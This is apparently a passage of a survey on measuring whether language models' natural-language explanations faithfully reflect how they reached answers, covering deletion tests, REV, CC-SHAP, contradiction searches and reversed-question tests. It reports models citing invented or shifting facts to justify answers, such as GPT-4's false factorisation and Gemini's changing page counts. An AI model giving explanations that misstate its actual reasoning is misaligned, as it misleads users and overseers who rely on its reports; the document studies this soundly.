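# Measuring the faithfulness of natural-language explanations that introduce content absent from the input

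## Explanations that say more than the input, and what it means for them to be faithful

A language model that answers a question can also write reasons for its answer. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, have long studied whether such reasons describe what produced the answer or only sound as if they do. This is hardest to determine when the explanation contains something that the question did not.

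The running example is a user who asks a model whether a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The model answers yes and explains that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Neither figure is in the question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used a version in which a bee hummingbird has to balance a scale with a pea on it, followed by a question about a dollar bill. The shorter wording used here is close to that of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

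The two figures are added claims, which are facts, rules or reasons that an explanation states but the input does not. A reader will probably infer that the model recalled two weights and compared them. It may have, but it could also have answered "yes" because its training text mostly treats birds as bigger than vegetables, and then produced the figures because explanations of such answers usually contain figures.

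### Kinds of explanation and kinds of added claim

An extractive explanation selects words from the input, so for the hummingbird question it could do little more than mark "hummingbird", "heavier" and "pea". A free-text explanation is in the model's own words, which need not appear in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) make much the same distinction in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human-written explanations. They note that free text suits reasoning tasks because explanations for those tasks have to contain information from outside the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes how research has since moved from highlighted words towards free-form text and step-by-step reasoning.

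Some added claims are background facts, such as the hummingbird's 2 grams, and others are general rules, which can be tested in different ways. One of the worked examples in Chen and colleagues' prompts explains that a pear floats because its density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre (a background fact) and because objects less dense than water float (a rule). We can check the pear's density in a reference book. The rule also has consequences for other questions, such as whether an apple or an anvil floats, so the model's answers to those questions can help test it too.

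An explanation may also describe a procedure, such as "I compared the two weights". This is a claim about the model, so it can't be checked in a reference book. Often the procedure is only implied, and then readers disagree about what the explanation implies about the model's answers to other questions. Chen and colleagues discuss an explanation that compared a monkey's average lifespan of about 20 years with a human's 80. Some annotators thought it showed how the model would answer any question of the form "Can A outlive B?", including one about turtles and sharks. Others thought it didn't help with the turtle and shark question because it gave no lifespan for either animal.

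Explanations can also contain invented details, which neither the input nor any relevant background supports. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) read explanations from their early neural networks and found most of them on topic, but also found a stray mention of camouflage.

### Why some tasks need them

Camburu and colleagues also created e-SNLI, one of the two datasets used in much of the later testing. It adds human explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs from a standard collection for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, one sentence describes a white race dog wearing a number and running on the track, and the other describes the dog running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither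 sentence states this, but the contradiction depends on it. The researchers planned for such additions. Annotators highlighted the important words before writing an explanation, and an automatic check ensured that they also used words they had not highlighted, because a correct explanation needs other words to state the link between the key ones.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other dataset, CoS-E, which contains human explanations for the answers to multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The annotator's explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Here too the annotators supplied highlights as well as prose.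 A classifier that saw only the questions and options chose correctly 63.8 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 70.0 percent with the highlighted words and 89.8 percent with the free-text explanations. This comparison overstates the benefit of free text, since the annotators knew the right answer and 58 percent of their explanations contained it. Still, the highlights could not supply the missing knowledge, because they only marked words that the classifier could already see.

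An added claim is therefore not a defect in itself. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, go further and treat new information as the whole purpose of an explanation. In their example of a vacuous explanation, the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the explanation states that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. This only restates the question and answer, so it contains no new claim to test. An informative explanation does contain new claims, which may be wrong about the world or about the model.

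### Faithfulness, plausibility and truth

The usual definition of faithfulness, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Training a system to imitate human explanations will make its explanations more plausible, but nothing in that training encourages faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

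Two of their guidelines apply directly to added claims. The first is that people should not rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that a test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers as its standard. When a model gets a question wrong, its output still has causes, and a faithful explanation describes them. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model's computation in some way, and the useful thing to measure is how far and how often it can be relied on.

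Language models have been able to write plausible explanations for some time. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) reported that crowdworkers often preferred explanations by OpenAI's GPT-3 to the human-written ones in existing datasets, though GPT-3 was weaker at providing new information and at supporting the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite newer studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They add that plausibility depends on the reader, since a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms in which a doctor sees the mistake at once.

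Factual truth is distinct from both plausibility and faithfulness. It overlaps with plausibility in practice because raters usually consider factual correctness when they judge plausibility, but people can find false claims convincing and true ones odd. A false claim can also be faithful if the model relied on it.

### Three questions about an added claim

One can therefore ask whether any added claim is true, whether the model holds it, and whether the answer depended on it. A model holds a claim if its other answers agree with the claim across wordings and contexts, so this definition doesn't require a theory of machine belief.

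In the hummingbird example, we can answer the first question with a good scale. For the second, we can ask the model in several ways what a pea weighs and check whether it consistently says 1 gram. The third question is about faithfulness, and answering it requires causal evidence about whether the model would have answered differently if it had had a different figure for the pea's weight.

If both figures are right and the model repeats them whenever someone asks, but its answer came from the loose association of birds with bigness, then the explanation is unfaithful even though its claims are true and the model holds them. An explanation can also be faithful and contain a falsehood. This would happen if real peas weigh much less than a gram, but the model has stored 1 gram and did compare it with 2. Such a false claim can help a reader predict the model's other mistakes. In one of Chen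 and colleagues' worked examples, the explanation is that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. If the model does work from that figure, a reader can expect it to answer that a tiger would beat the elephant too.

Their best-known case shows that a model can explain an answer with factually correct background information, then give another answer that is inconsistent with it. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no.

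The previous example came from a 2023 model, but Mayne and colleagues report something similar from GPT-5.2, which cited a rule to explain its choice. In a traffic dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A principle of inaction would mean driving on in both versions, so it cannot by itself explain both answers. The difference could be chance, because each model gave only one output per input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that identical inputs can yield different outputs from run to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way on the same question, which makes a fluke less likely.

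### Before or after the answer

The third question also depends on when the model writes the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so its words cannot have caused it, although the stored fact behind them may have. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before it answers and uses that text as it continues. Once "a pea weighs 1 gram" is in the chain, the claim can affect the answer even if the model does not hold it and would give another figure in another conversation.

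Rajani and colleagues called explaining before answering "reasoning" and explaining afterward "rationalization", names that make the first sound more trustworthy than it may be. A chain of thought written before the answer can affect it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. Early systems tried to ensure an effect by using two networks. In one experiment by Camburu and colleagues, the first network wrote an explanation and the second chose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy was about 82 percent, compared with about 84 percent for a network that predicted first. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) observed in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that the first network must implicitly choose an answer before it can explain one. Its text may then pass on a decision already made, even though it reads as an argument for that decision.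 A single model that writes a chain of thought can also bypass the text and answer directly from the original question, which remains in its input.

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer from the one it would have given without the request.

### Deletion tests, and why they stop at the edge of the input

For extractive explanations there is a direct way to get at cause: delete the selected words and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned this into two scores. Let *x* be the input, *r* the selected words, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Then

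comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence when the selected words are removed, so those words mattered. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the selected words alone support nearly the same prediction as the full text.

Suppose a classifier rates a film review negative with probability 0.95 (the numbers here are invented). The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it, and the explanation highlights only "extraordinarily horrendous". Removing those two words lowers the probability to 0.70, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. Keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.93, so sufficiency is 0.02. The highlight is enough for the prediction, but it leaves out other evidence, since the refusal to waste words also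 points to a negative review.

The scores do vary with how the words are selected. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues averaged comprehensiveness over selections of several sizes. Words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's responses to altered inputs, scored 0.437, while random words scored 0.081. Both e-SNLI and CoS-E include free-text explanations as well as highlights, but the benchmark used only the highlights.

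The formulas show why. If *r* is "a pea weighs 1 gram", the question doesn't contain those words, so *x* without *r* is just *x*. Comprehensiveness is then zero whatever the model did, although a zero would normally count as evidence that the claim had no influence. Deleting "pea" instead would probably change the answer, but only because the question would no longer specify what to compare with the bird. A model that relied on a vague sense of size would fail in the same way as one that relied on grams. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that free-text explanations lack the direct mapping to input words that deletion needs. One of the paper's tests instead inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation reflects them.

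Sufficiency can still be tested by giving the model the explanation in place of the question, but this changes the computation, because the model now reads the pea's weight in its prompt instead of supplying the figure itself. The explanation may also make little sense without the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith trained models to pick the answer from human-written explanations, with and without the question. On the first version of CoS-E, which had three answer options, accuracy was 84.8 percent from the explanation alone and 90.4 percent with the question added. On the later version, which had five, it was 68.6 percent from the explanation alone and 80.8 percent with the question. On e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, the gap was only about one point. A poor sufficiency score may therefore mean only that the writer assumed the reader had seen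 the question.

Deletion has become less dependable even for words that are in the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to models that still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted, apparently from parametric knowledge, which is what a model stored in training rather than what is in its prompt. If an explanation credited the deleted words, an unchanged answer counts against it. An unchanged answer doesn't count against an added claim in the same way, because a model that relies on stored facts is the kind whose added claims might be faithful, and deleting words from the question doesn't change its stored figure for the pea.

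## Statistical links between the explanation and the answer

Researchers cannot test an added claim by deleting it from the question, because the question never contained it, so some have looked for weaker evidence. If the same processing produces a model's answer and its explanation, the two should be statistically related. For example, they should degrade under the same conditions and depend on the same words in the question. Tests for such a relation work on any free-text explanation, whatever it adds, but they do not show that a stated reason affected the answer.

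### Building the link in

The pair of networks described earlier links the explanation to the answer by design, because the second network answers from the first one's explanation alone, but it can be less accurate than a single network. In a 2020 study, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared such a pair with a single network that wrote an answer and then an explanation, using T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. On e-SNLI the pair was nearly as accurate, at 89.1 percent against 90.8. On CoS-E it did far worse, with 53.5 percent against 64.8 on the three-option version and 45.5 against 55.6 on the five-option version, even though the pair had twice as many parameters.

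The problem had two causes. The answering network did not receive the question, which many of the explanations rely on, and the explaining network was not trained on the answer labels, although it had to choose an answer implicitly. To measure the effect of the missing labels, the researchers gave explanations from both systems to the same answering network. On three-option CoS-E, it chose correctly 62.0 percent of the time with the single network's explanations and 53.5 percent with the explaining network's. Without the question, it could not correct a misleading explanation.

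For tasks that need added claims, the design that guarantees a link between explanation and answer gave worse answers and less informative explanations. A single large network that learns both to answer and to imitate human explanations doesn't guarantee this link, because it could become good at each without using the same information for both. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this problem.

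### Robustness equivalence

The first test checks whether noise damages the answer and the explanation together. The researchers add random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and increase its variance in steps. At each step they count how many answers have changed and measure how useful the explanations are. Usefulness is the accuracy of a classifier given the question and the explanation, minus the accuracy of one given only the question. If noise makes the explanations much less useful but leaves the answers unchanged, or the reverse, the two cannot be closely linked inside the model.

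On the CoS-E question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 kept answering "have fun" up to a variance of 15. Its explanations changed in wording but still made sense, such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20 it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The whole three-option dataset showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling most steeply between 15 and 20 and the explanations least useful at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew similar conclusions for e-SNLI and the five-option version.

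This evidence is weaker than it looks, because heavy noise destroys a model's ability to write English at all, and two unrelated networks could fail at about the same noise level if they were equally fragile. The test would detect a model that kept producing good explanations after its answers had collapsed, which T5 did not do.

### Feature importance agreement

The other test measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words. For each input word, the researchers calculate how strongly a tiny change in its vector would affect the model's score for the answer. They do the same for the explanation, adding up the effects on all its words. Then they hide the 10, 20 or 30 percent of input words that matter most to the answer, retrain the model on the shortened inputs, and measure how much less useful its explanations become. They also do the reverse, hiding the words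 that matter most to the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers. As a baseline, they hide random words.

If the word "friends" matters most to the answer "have fun", for instance, hiding it should also hurt an explanation about having a good time with friends. On all three datasets, hiding the words important to either the answer or the explanation hurt the other more than hiding random words did. The overlap was only partial, since hiding the words important to the explanation hurt answers less than hiding the words important to the answers themselves.

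The random baseline is easy to beat because a random choice will often hide words like "a" and "are", while "hamburger" and "friends" would matter to almost any task based on that question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also object that both tests' similarity thresholds were loose and that nobody had checked how much the results depended on other design choices. T5-Base is tiny by current standards, so its passing results are mainly of historical interest. Wiegreffe and colleagues described the properties they tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

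### What an explanation adds to a restatement

Unlike these two tests, the REV score, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, distinguishes an explanation that adds something from one that repeats the question. It measures how much more an explanation helps a predictor identify the answer than a vacuous restatement does.

The mathematics comes from information theory. Ordinary mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another to an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. V-information replaces the ideal observer with the best predictor in a chosen family V, such as all the versions of a language model that further training could produce. The conditional form counts only what goes beyond a baseline. With *R* for the explanation, *Y* for the answer and *B* for the vacuous restatement,

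*I*<sub>V</sub>(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *B*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *R*, *B*)

Each *H*<sub>V</sub> is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for the best predictor in the family. For a single explanation *r* of an answer *y*, the score is

REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

where *g*′ is a predictor that receives only the restatement *b*, and *g* is one that receives the explanation as well. Averaging over a test set gives the score for a whole system.

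The mushroom question again serves as an example, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms. The predictor gets the vacuous restatement without the question, so it may be uncertain which part of the sentence is the answer. In this example, it gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6. An explanation that cold slows spoilage raises this to 0.9, so REV is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the restatement leaves the probability at 0.6 and scores 0. One that recommends a dry cupboard lowers it to 0.3 and scores about −0.69.

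Chen and colleagues trained T5 Large predictors on human-written explanations. The REV score was good at separating relevant information from text that merely contained the answer. For a question about how dogs communicate, a human explanation that a bark is a dog's sharp cry scored 2.11, while the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. On 230 questions from ECQA, a later collection of human explanations for commonsense questions, crowdworkers ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as REV did.

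But the formula uses only the text of the explanation, not how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Suppose one model answers the hummingbird question by comparing stored weights, and another answers from the vague idea that birds are big. If both write "the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram", they get identical scores. The claim adds new information in both cases, but only the first model used it to reach its answer.

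The new information doesn't have to be true either. When Chen and colleagues added noise to a model's input, it answered that a day of housework is likely to cause "backache", which it wrongly explained as an inability to move in a straight line. That explanation scored 1.33, almost the same as the explanation for its original answer, "get tired", which scored 1.36. The researchers also scored reasoning from two large models of the time. GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and Google's LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59 percent. REV doesn't penalise wrong answers because it measures support for whatever answer the model gave. A measure of faithfulness shouldn't penalise them either, but for a different reason.

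REV can also fail at measuring new information. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. The bare sentence "The answer is True" and its counterpart for false answers scored 0.147 on average, while the human-written facts scored −0.038. With only two possible answers, the vacuous restatement can give the answer away, which leaves the facts nothing to add. REV's correlation with human ratings of individual explanations was only 0.05. *RORA*'s own score, which uses a predictor trained to ignore words that leak the answer, reached 0.36. This score also relies on outside predictors, so it is no closer to measuring whether the model used the facts.

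### Comparing the contributions of input words

Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP, which again uses the model being explained. It is a finer version of feature importance agreement that needs no retraining and gives a score for each explanation. The calculation starts from Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input words and the result is the probability of the model's output. The Shapley value of "pea" is the average change in that probability when "pea" is added, taken over all the combinations of other words that could already be present.

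The contributions φ then need a common scale, so each is divided by the sum of their absolute sizes:

*r*<sub>j</sub> = φ<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> |φ<sub>i</sub>|

For an explanation, the researchers calculate these ratios for each word the model generates and average them. This gives one list of contributions to the answer and another of contributions to the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

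Suppose the hummingbird question had only three words, "hummingbird", "heavier" and "pea" (all numbers here are invented). The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 with all three hidden and 0.90 with all three present. Shapley values always add up to this difference, here 0.40, and they might be 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. Dividing each by 0.40 gives the first row of the table, and the other rows are two possible explanations.

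| Output | hummingbird | heavier | pea | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Explanation A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Explanation B | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

For explanation A, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.40. As vectors, the two lists have lengths 0.663 and 0.648, and dividing 0.40 by the product of these lengths gives 0.93. Explanation B draws mainly on "pea", and "hummingbird" made its wording slightly less likely, so it has little in common with the answer.

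Real questions are longer, and the number of combinations doubles with each word, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled the combinations. One example still took about four minutes. They tested 11 open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Average scores for post-hoc explanations ranged from −0.27 to 0.26, far below explanation A's 0.93. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions on every task. Falcon showed no clear pattern, and model size made no consistent difference.

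The highest average, 0.35, was for chains of thought by GPT-2, the weakest model, on a task where its accuracy was no better than chance. A model can evidently use the same input words for its answer and its reasoning even when it can't do the task.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input words contribute to it and to the answer in similar ways, although they call what CC-SHAP measures self-consistency. But an explanation has to do more than the answer does. Even if the model did compare the two weights, "pea" might contribute heavily to an explanation that states the pea's weight, while "hummingbird" contributes more to the single word "yes". Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody knows how much the processing behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful,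 and they had no cases of known faithfulness to use in setting a threshold.

Scores also depend on the method used to calculate the contributions. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced Shapley values with faster methods to study more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations by two small Llama 3 models. The methods were LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input moves from a blank to the real question. For the larger model on ECQA, average cosine similarity was only 0.08 with LIME and 0.02 with the gradient method. Rank correlation, which compares only how the words rank in importance, was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with gradients, and it separated better explanations from worse ones more clearly than cosine similarity did.

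Admoni and colleagues then used both methods to rank five explanations for each of about 10,900 questions. LIME and the gradient method ranked the same explanation first about 20 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers trained models to prefer high-scoring explanations, scores rose under the method used in training but mostly not under the others. Unless there is a reason to trust one method over another, a high score for a single explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

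Researchers still use CC-SHAP. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used it and one other test to measure whether quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, makes explanations less faithful. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found average declines of up to 3.9 percent. Because the choice of attribution method matters so much, such a small decline is difficult to interpret as a change in faithfulness.

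### Where the added claim disappears

The table above has no column for "2 grams" or "1 gram" because CC-SHAP measures only the contributions of input words. An added claim is reflected only through the input words that prompted it. CC-SHAP can measure how much "hummingbird" contributed to "2 grams", but not how much "2 grams" contributed to "yes". If the model had written "3 grams" because of the same input words, the score could be identical. It could also be identical for a model that compared weights and one that relied on birds being big, since both would need "hummingbird" and "pea".

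In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much credit such a restriction can leave out. Nguyen asked a small language model 120 factual questions and calculated what contributed to each word of its answers. When the model's own earlier words could also receive credit, they received 29 percent of it and the question received 25 percent. But crediting generated words changes what the scores mean. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that "noir" comes next, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black" in the prompt.

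For a chain of thought, including generated words in the attribution would at least allow "a pea weighs 1 gram" to count as a possible influence on the answer that follows. This wouldn't help with a post-hoc explanation, where the possible cause is a fact stored in the model's weights, which attribution over text can't detect.

### A necessary condition

An explanation and an answer can be closely associated because they share a cause. The word "hummingbird" may prompt the answer "yes" through the idea that birds are big, and prompt "2 grams" in the explanation through a remembered fact. Both outputs then depend on the same word, although the remembered weight did not affect the answer.

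*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes between sufficient and necessary chains of thought. A chain is sufficient if an outside model can predict the answer from it with little uncertainty, and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. A chain can be sufficient without being necessary when the model answers directly from the prompt and writes reasoning that happens to fit. Researchers can show sufficiency from transcripts alone, but they have to intervene to show necessity.

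Predictive value and causal influence do not always occur together in practice either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes one study in which a monitor reading the chain of thought succeeded, although nobody had verified that the chain was faithful. In another study, there was causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but the monitor failed even with full information about the task.

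Testing for association can therefore give stronger evidence against an explanation than for one. If hiding "pea" completely changes the explanation but leaves the model just as confident in "yes", it is doubtful that the model compared two weights. If both the explanation and the confidence change, the model may have compared the weights, or it may have needed "pea" only to recognise something small.

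## Whether the model stands by the facts it cites

When a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because a pea weighs 1 gram, the most direct way to check that figure is to ask the model in a new conversation what a pea weighs. A researcher can also look for another question that leads the model to give a different weight. Both test the added claim itself, whereas the statistical tests examined it only indirectly, through the words of the question. These two approaches show whether the model is consistent about the claim, but showing that the answer depended on it takes a further argument.

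### Searching for contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, automated the search for contradictions. They tested the explain-first pair of networks from the e-SNLI study. They kept the first sentence of each pair (the premise) fixed and varied the second (the hypothesis), in four steps:

1. Train a reverse network that takes a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
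2. Take an explanation that the system has written and generate statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its terms into another template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Use the reverse network to turn each contradictory statement into a new hypothesis.
4. Give the system the new hypothesis with the old premise, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

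One premise described a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system predicted "entailment" with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." The premise doesn't mention where people snowboard, so both explanations add a claim.

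The search produced 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items. The researchers read 100 of the pairs and judged 82 percent of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs and a success rate of about 4.5 percent. They also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none.

A success rate like this depends on both the search and the model. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) improved the second step with ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts. Its method can add a "not" as well as remove one, swap an adjective or adverb for its antonym, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one. The paper compared this search with the earlier one on WT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters that explains its answers. On e-SNLI, the success rate rose from 2.19 to 12.88 percent, and the running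 time fell from 10 days to 40 minutes. When the hypothesis was that a man is on a motorbike, WT5 generated the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike", but when the hypothesis was that he is riding one, it generated "A dirt bike is not a motorbike".

On CoS-E, the better search succeeded for only 0.95 percent of questions. Still, WT5 contradicted itself there more than twice as often as CAGE, an older system, although people rated WT5's explanations higher.

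Jang and colleagues then added related ConceptNet facts to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. This prevented contradictions in 58 percent of the examples where the search had found them, though about a fifth of the examples that were contradictory afterward were new. But an explanation that repeats a fact from the input does not introduce that fact, so the improvement is weak evidence that the models' own stored facts became more stable.

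A contradiction between two explanations does not prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model asked two questions about the same picture. It answers that there is an animal "because there is a dog", and that there is no Husky "because there is no dog". If the model detected the dog when processing one question but not the other, both explanations are faithful.

The snowboarding pair shows this more clearly because the second network received only the explanation. The statement that snowboarding is not done outside therefore did lead to the label "contradiction", even though the system generated the opposite statement elsewhere. The first network may have selected a label before generating the explanation, but the inconsistency between the two statements doesn't show whether it did.

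### Asking about a cited fact in a new conversation

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied post-hoc explanations of wrong answers. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, each designed so that a wrong answer would need a specific false fact to support it. One set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was, so a model that answered "no" would have to invent a factor. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights and asked about a route that did not exist.

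The researchers then asked the same model, in a new session, about only the false claim from its explanation. GPT-4 had answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In the new session, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It had also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new session it gave Hale's college as Bowdoin.

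These rates are for older models. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 60 percent of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4 answered 83 percent wrongly. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. ChatGPT's rejection rate ranged from 37 percent for false factors to 97 percent for false flights.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' early commitment to an answer. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time, although theoretical results suggest that a model of this kind can't solve large primality or route problems in a single step. The first word was therefore partly a guess that the explanation had to fit. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", error rates fell to 9 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 still rejected the false claim in 55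 of its 58 remaining errors.

For a post-hoc explanation, a rejection like this is fairly strong evidence of unfaithfulness. Only a stored belief that 13 divides 9677 could have influenced the answer, and the model's separate reply suggests that it had no such belief. But the correct reply about a false factor is always "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes even if it had no information about the numbers. A set of only primes offers no true factors for comparison.

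The new session matters because models adjust later statements to fit earlier ones. In an experiment in *DERELAB* (2026), six models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, judged first whether a conclusion still held after new information, and then whether that information weakened it. For most of them, accuracy on the second judgement changed when they made it first. Much of the original accuracy had come from matching the answer already given. Asking about the pea's weight right after the hummingbird answer would have the same problem.

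In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a more recent study of snowballing with a different design, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how much an unsupported claim raises the chance that the next claim is also unsupported. That chance rose by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters, although the larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. A detector based on disagreement among resampled outputs scored the follow-on claims about 30 percent lower than the first false one. An invented fact can therefore look stable across resamples once the preceding text has committed the model to it.

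*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and coding questions with either true or false background information in the prompt. False information lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2. This shows that newer models still build on false statements in the prompt. Because the researchers supplied those statements, the results don't measure how often models would reject false statements they had generated themselves.

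Testable claims are also harder to extract from ordinary explanations than from factorizations. In *Cross-Examiner* (2025), Villa, Chang and colleagues break explanations into subject, predicate and object, then turn these into yes-or-no questions with the answers that a consistent model should give. Human evaluators gave full marks to only 45 percent of the questions from the best version, and another 30 percent of attempts produced no usable question or expected answer, so some apparent contradictions will come from bad questions.

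### Reversing a comparison

The hummingbird question can be reversed to ask whether a pea is heavier than a hummingbird. Answering yes to both versions is contradictory, and if the model writes down the weights each time, we can see what changed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of towns. Here the model reasons before it answers, so the facts it cites could in principle have determined its answer.

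Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the question with lower accuracy went against that lean.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages in response to both questions. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it put that book at 800 pages or more in seven of ten responses and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages in all ten and again answered yes. Each response compares its two numbers sensibly, so the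 inconsistency is visible only when responses to the two questions are compared.

The table gives the rates for all the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. The last column is the share of unfaithful pairs in which, according to another language model's classification, the cited facts changed to suit the answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) | Share with shifting facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
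| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 67.2 |
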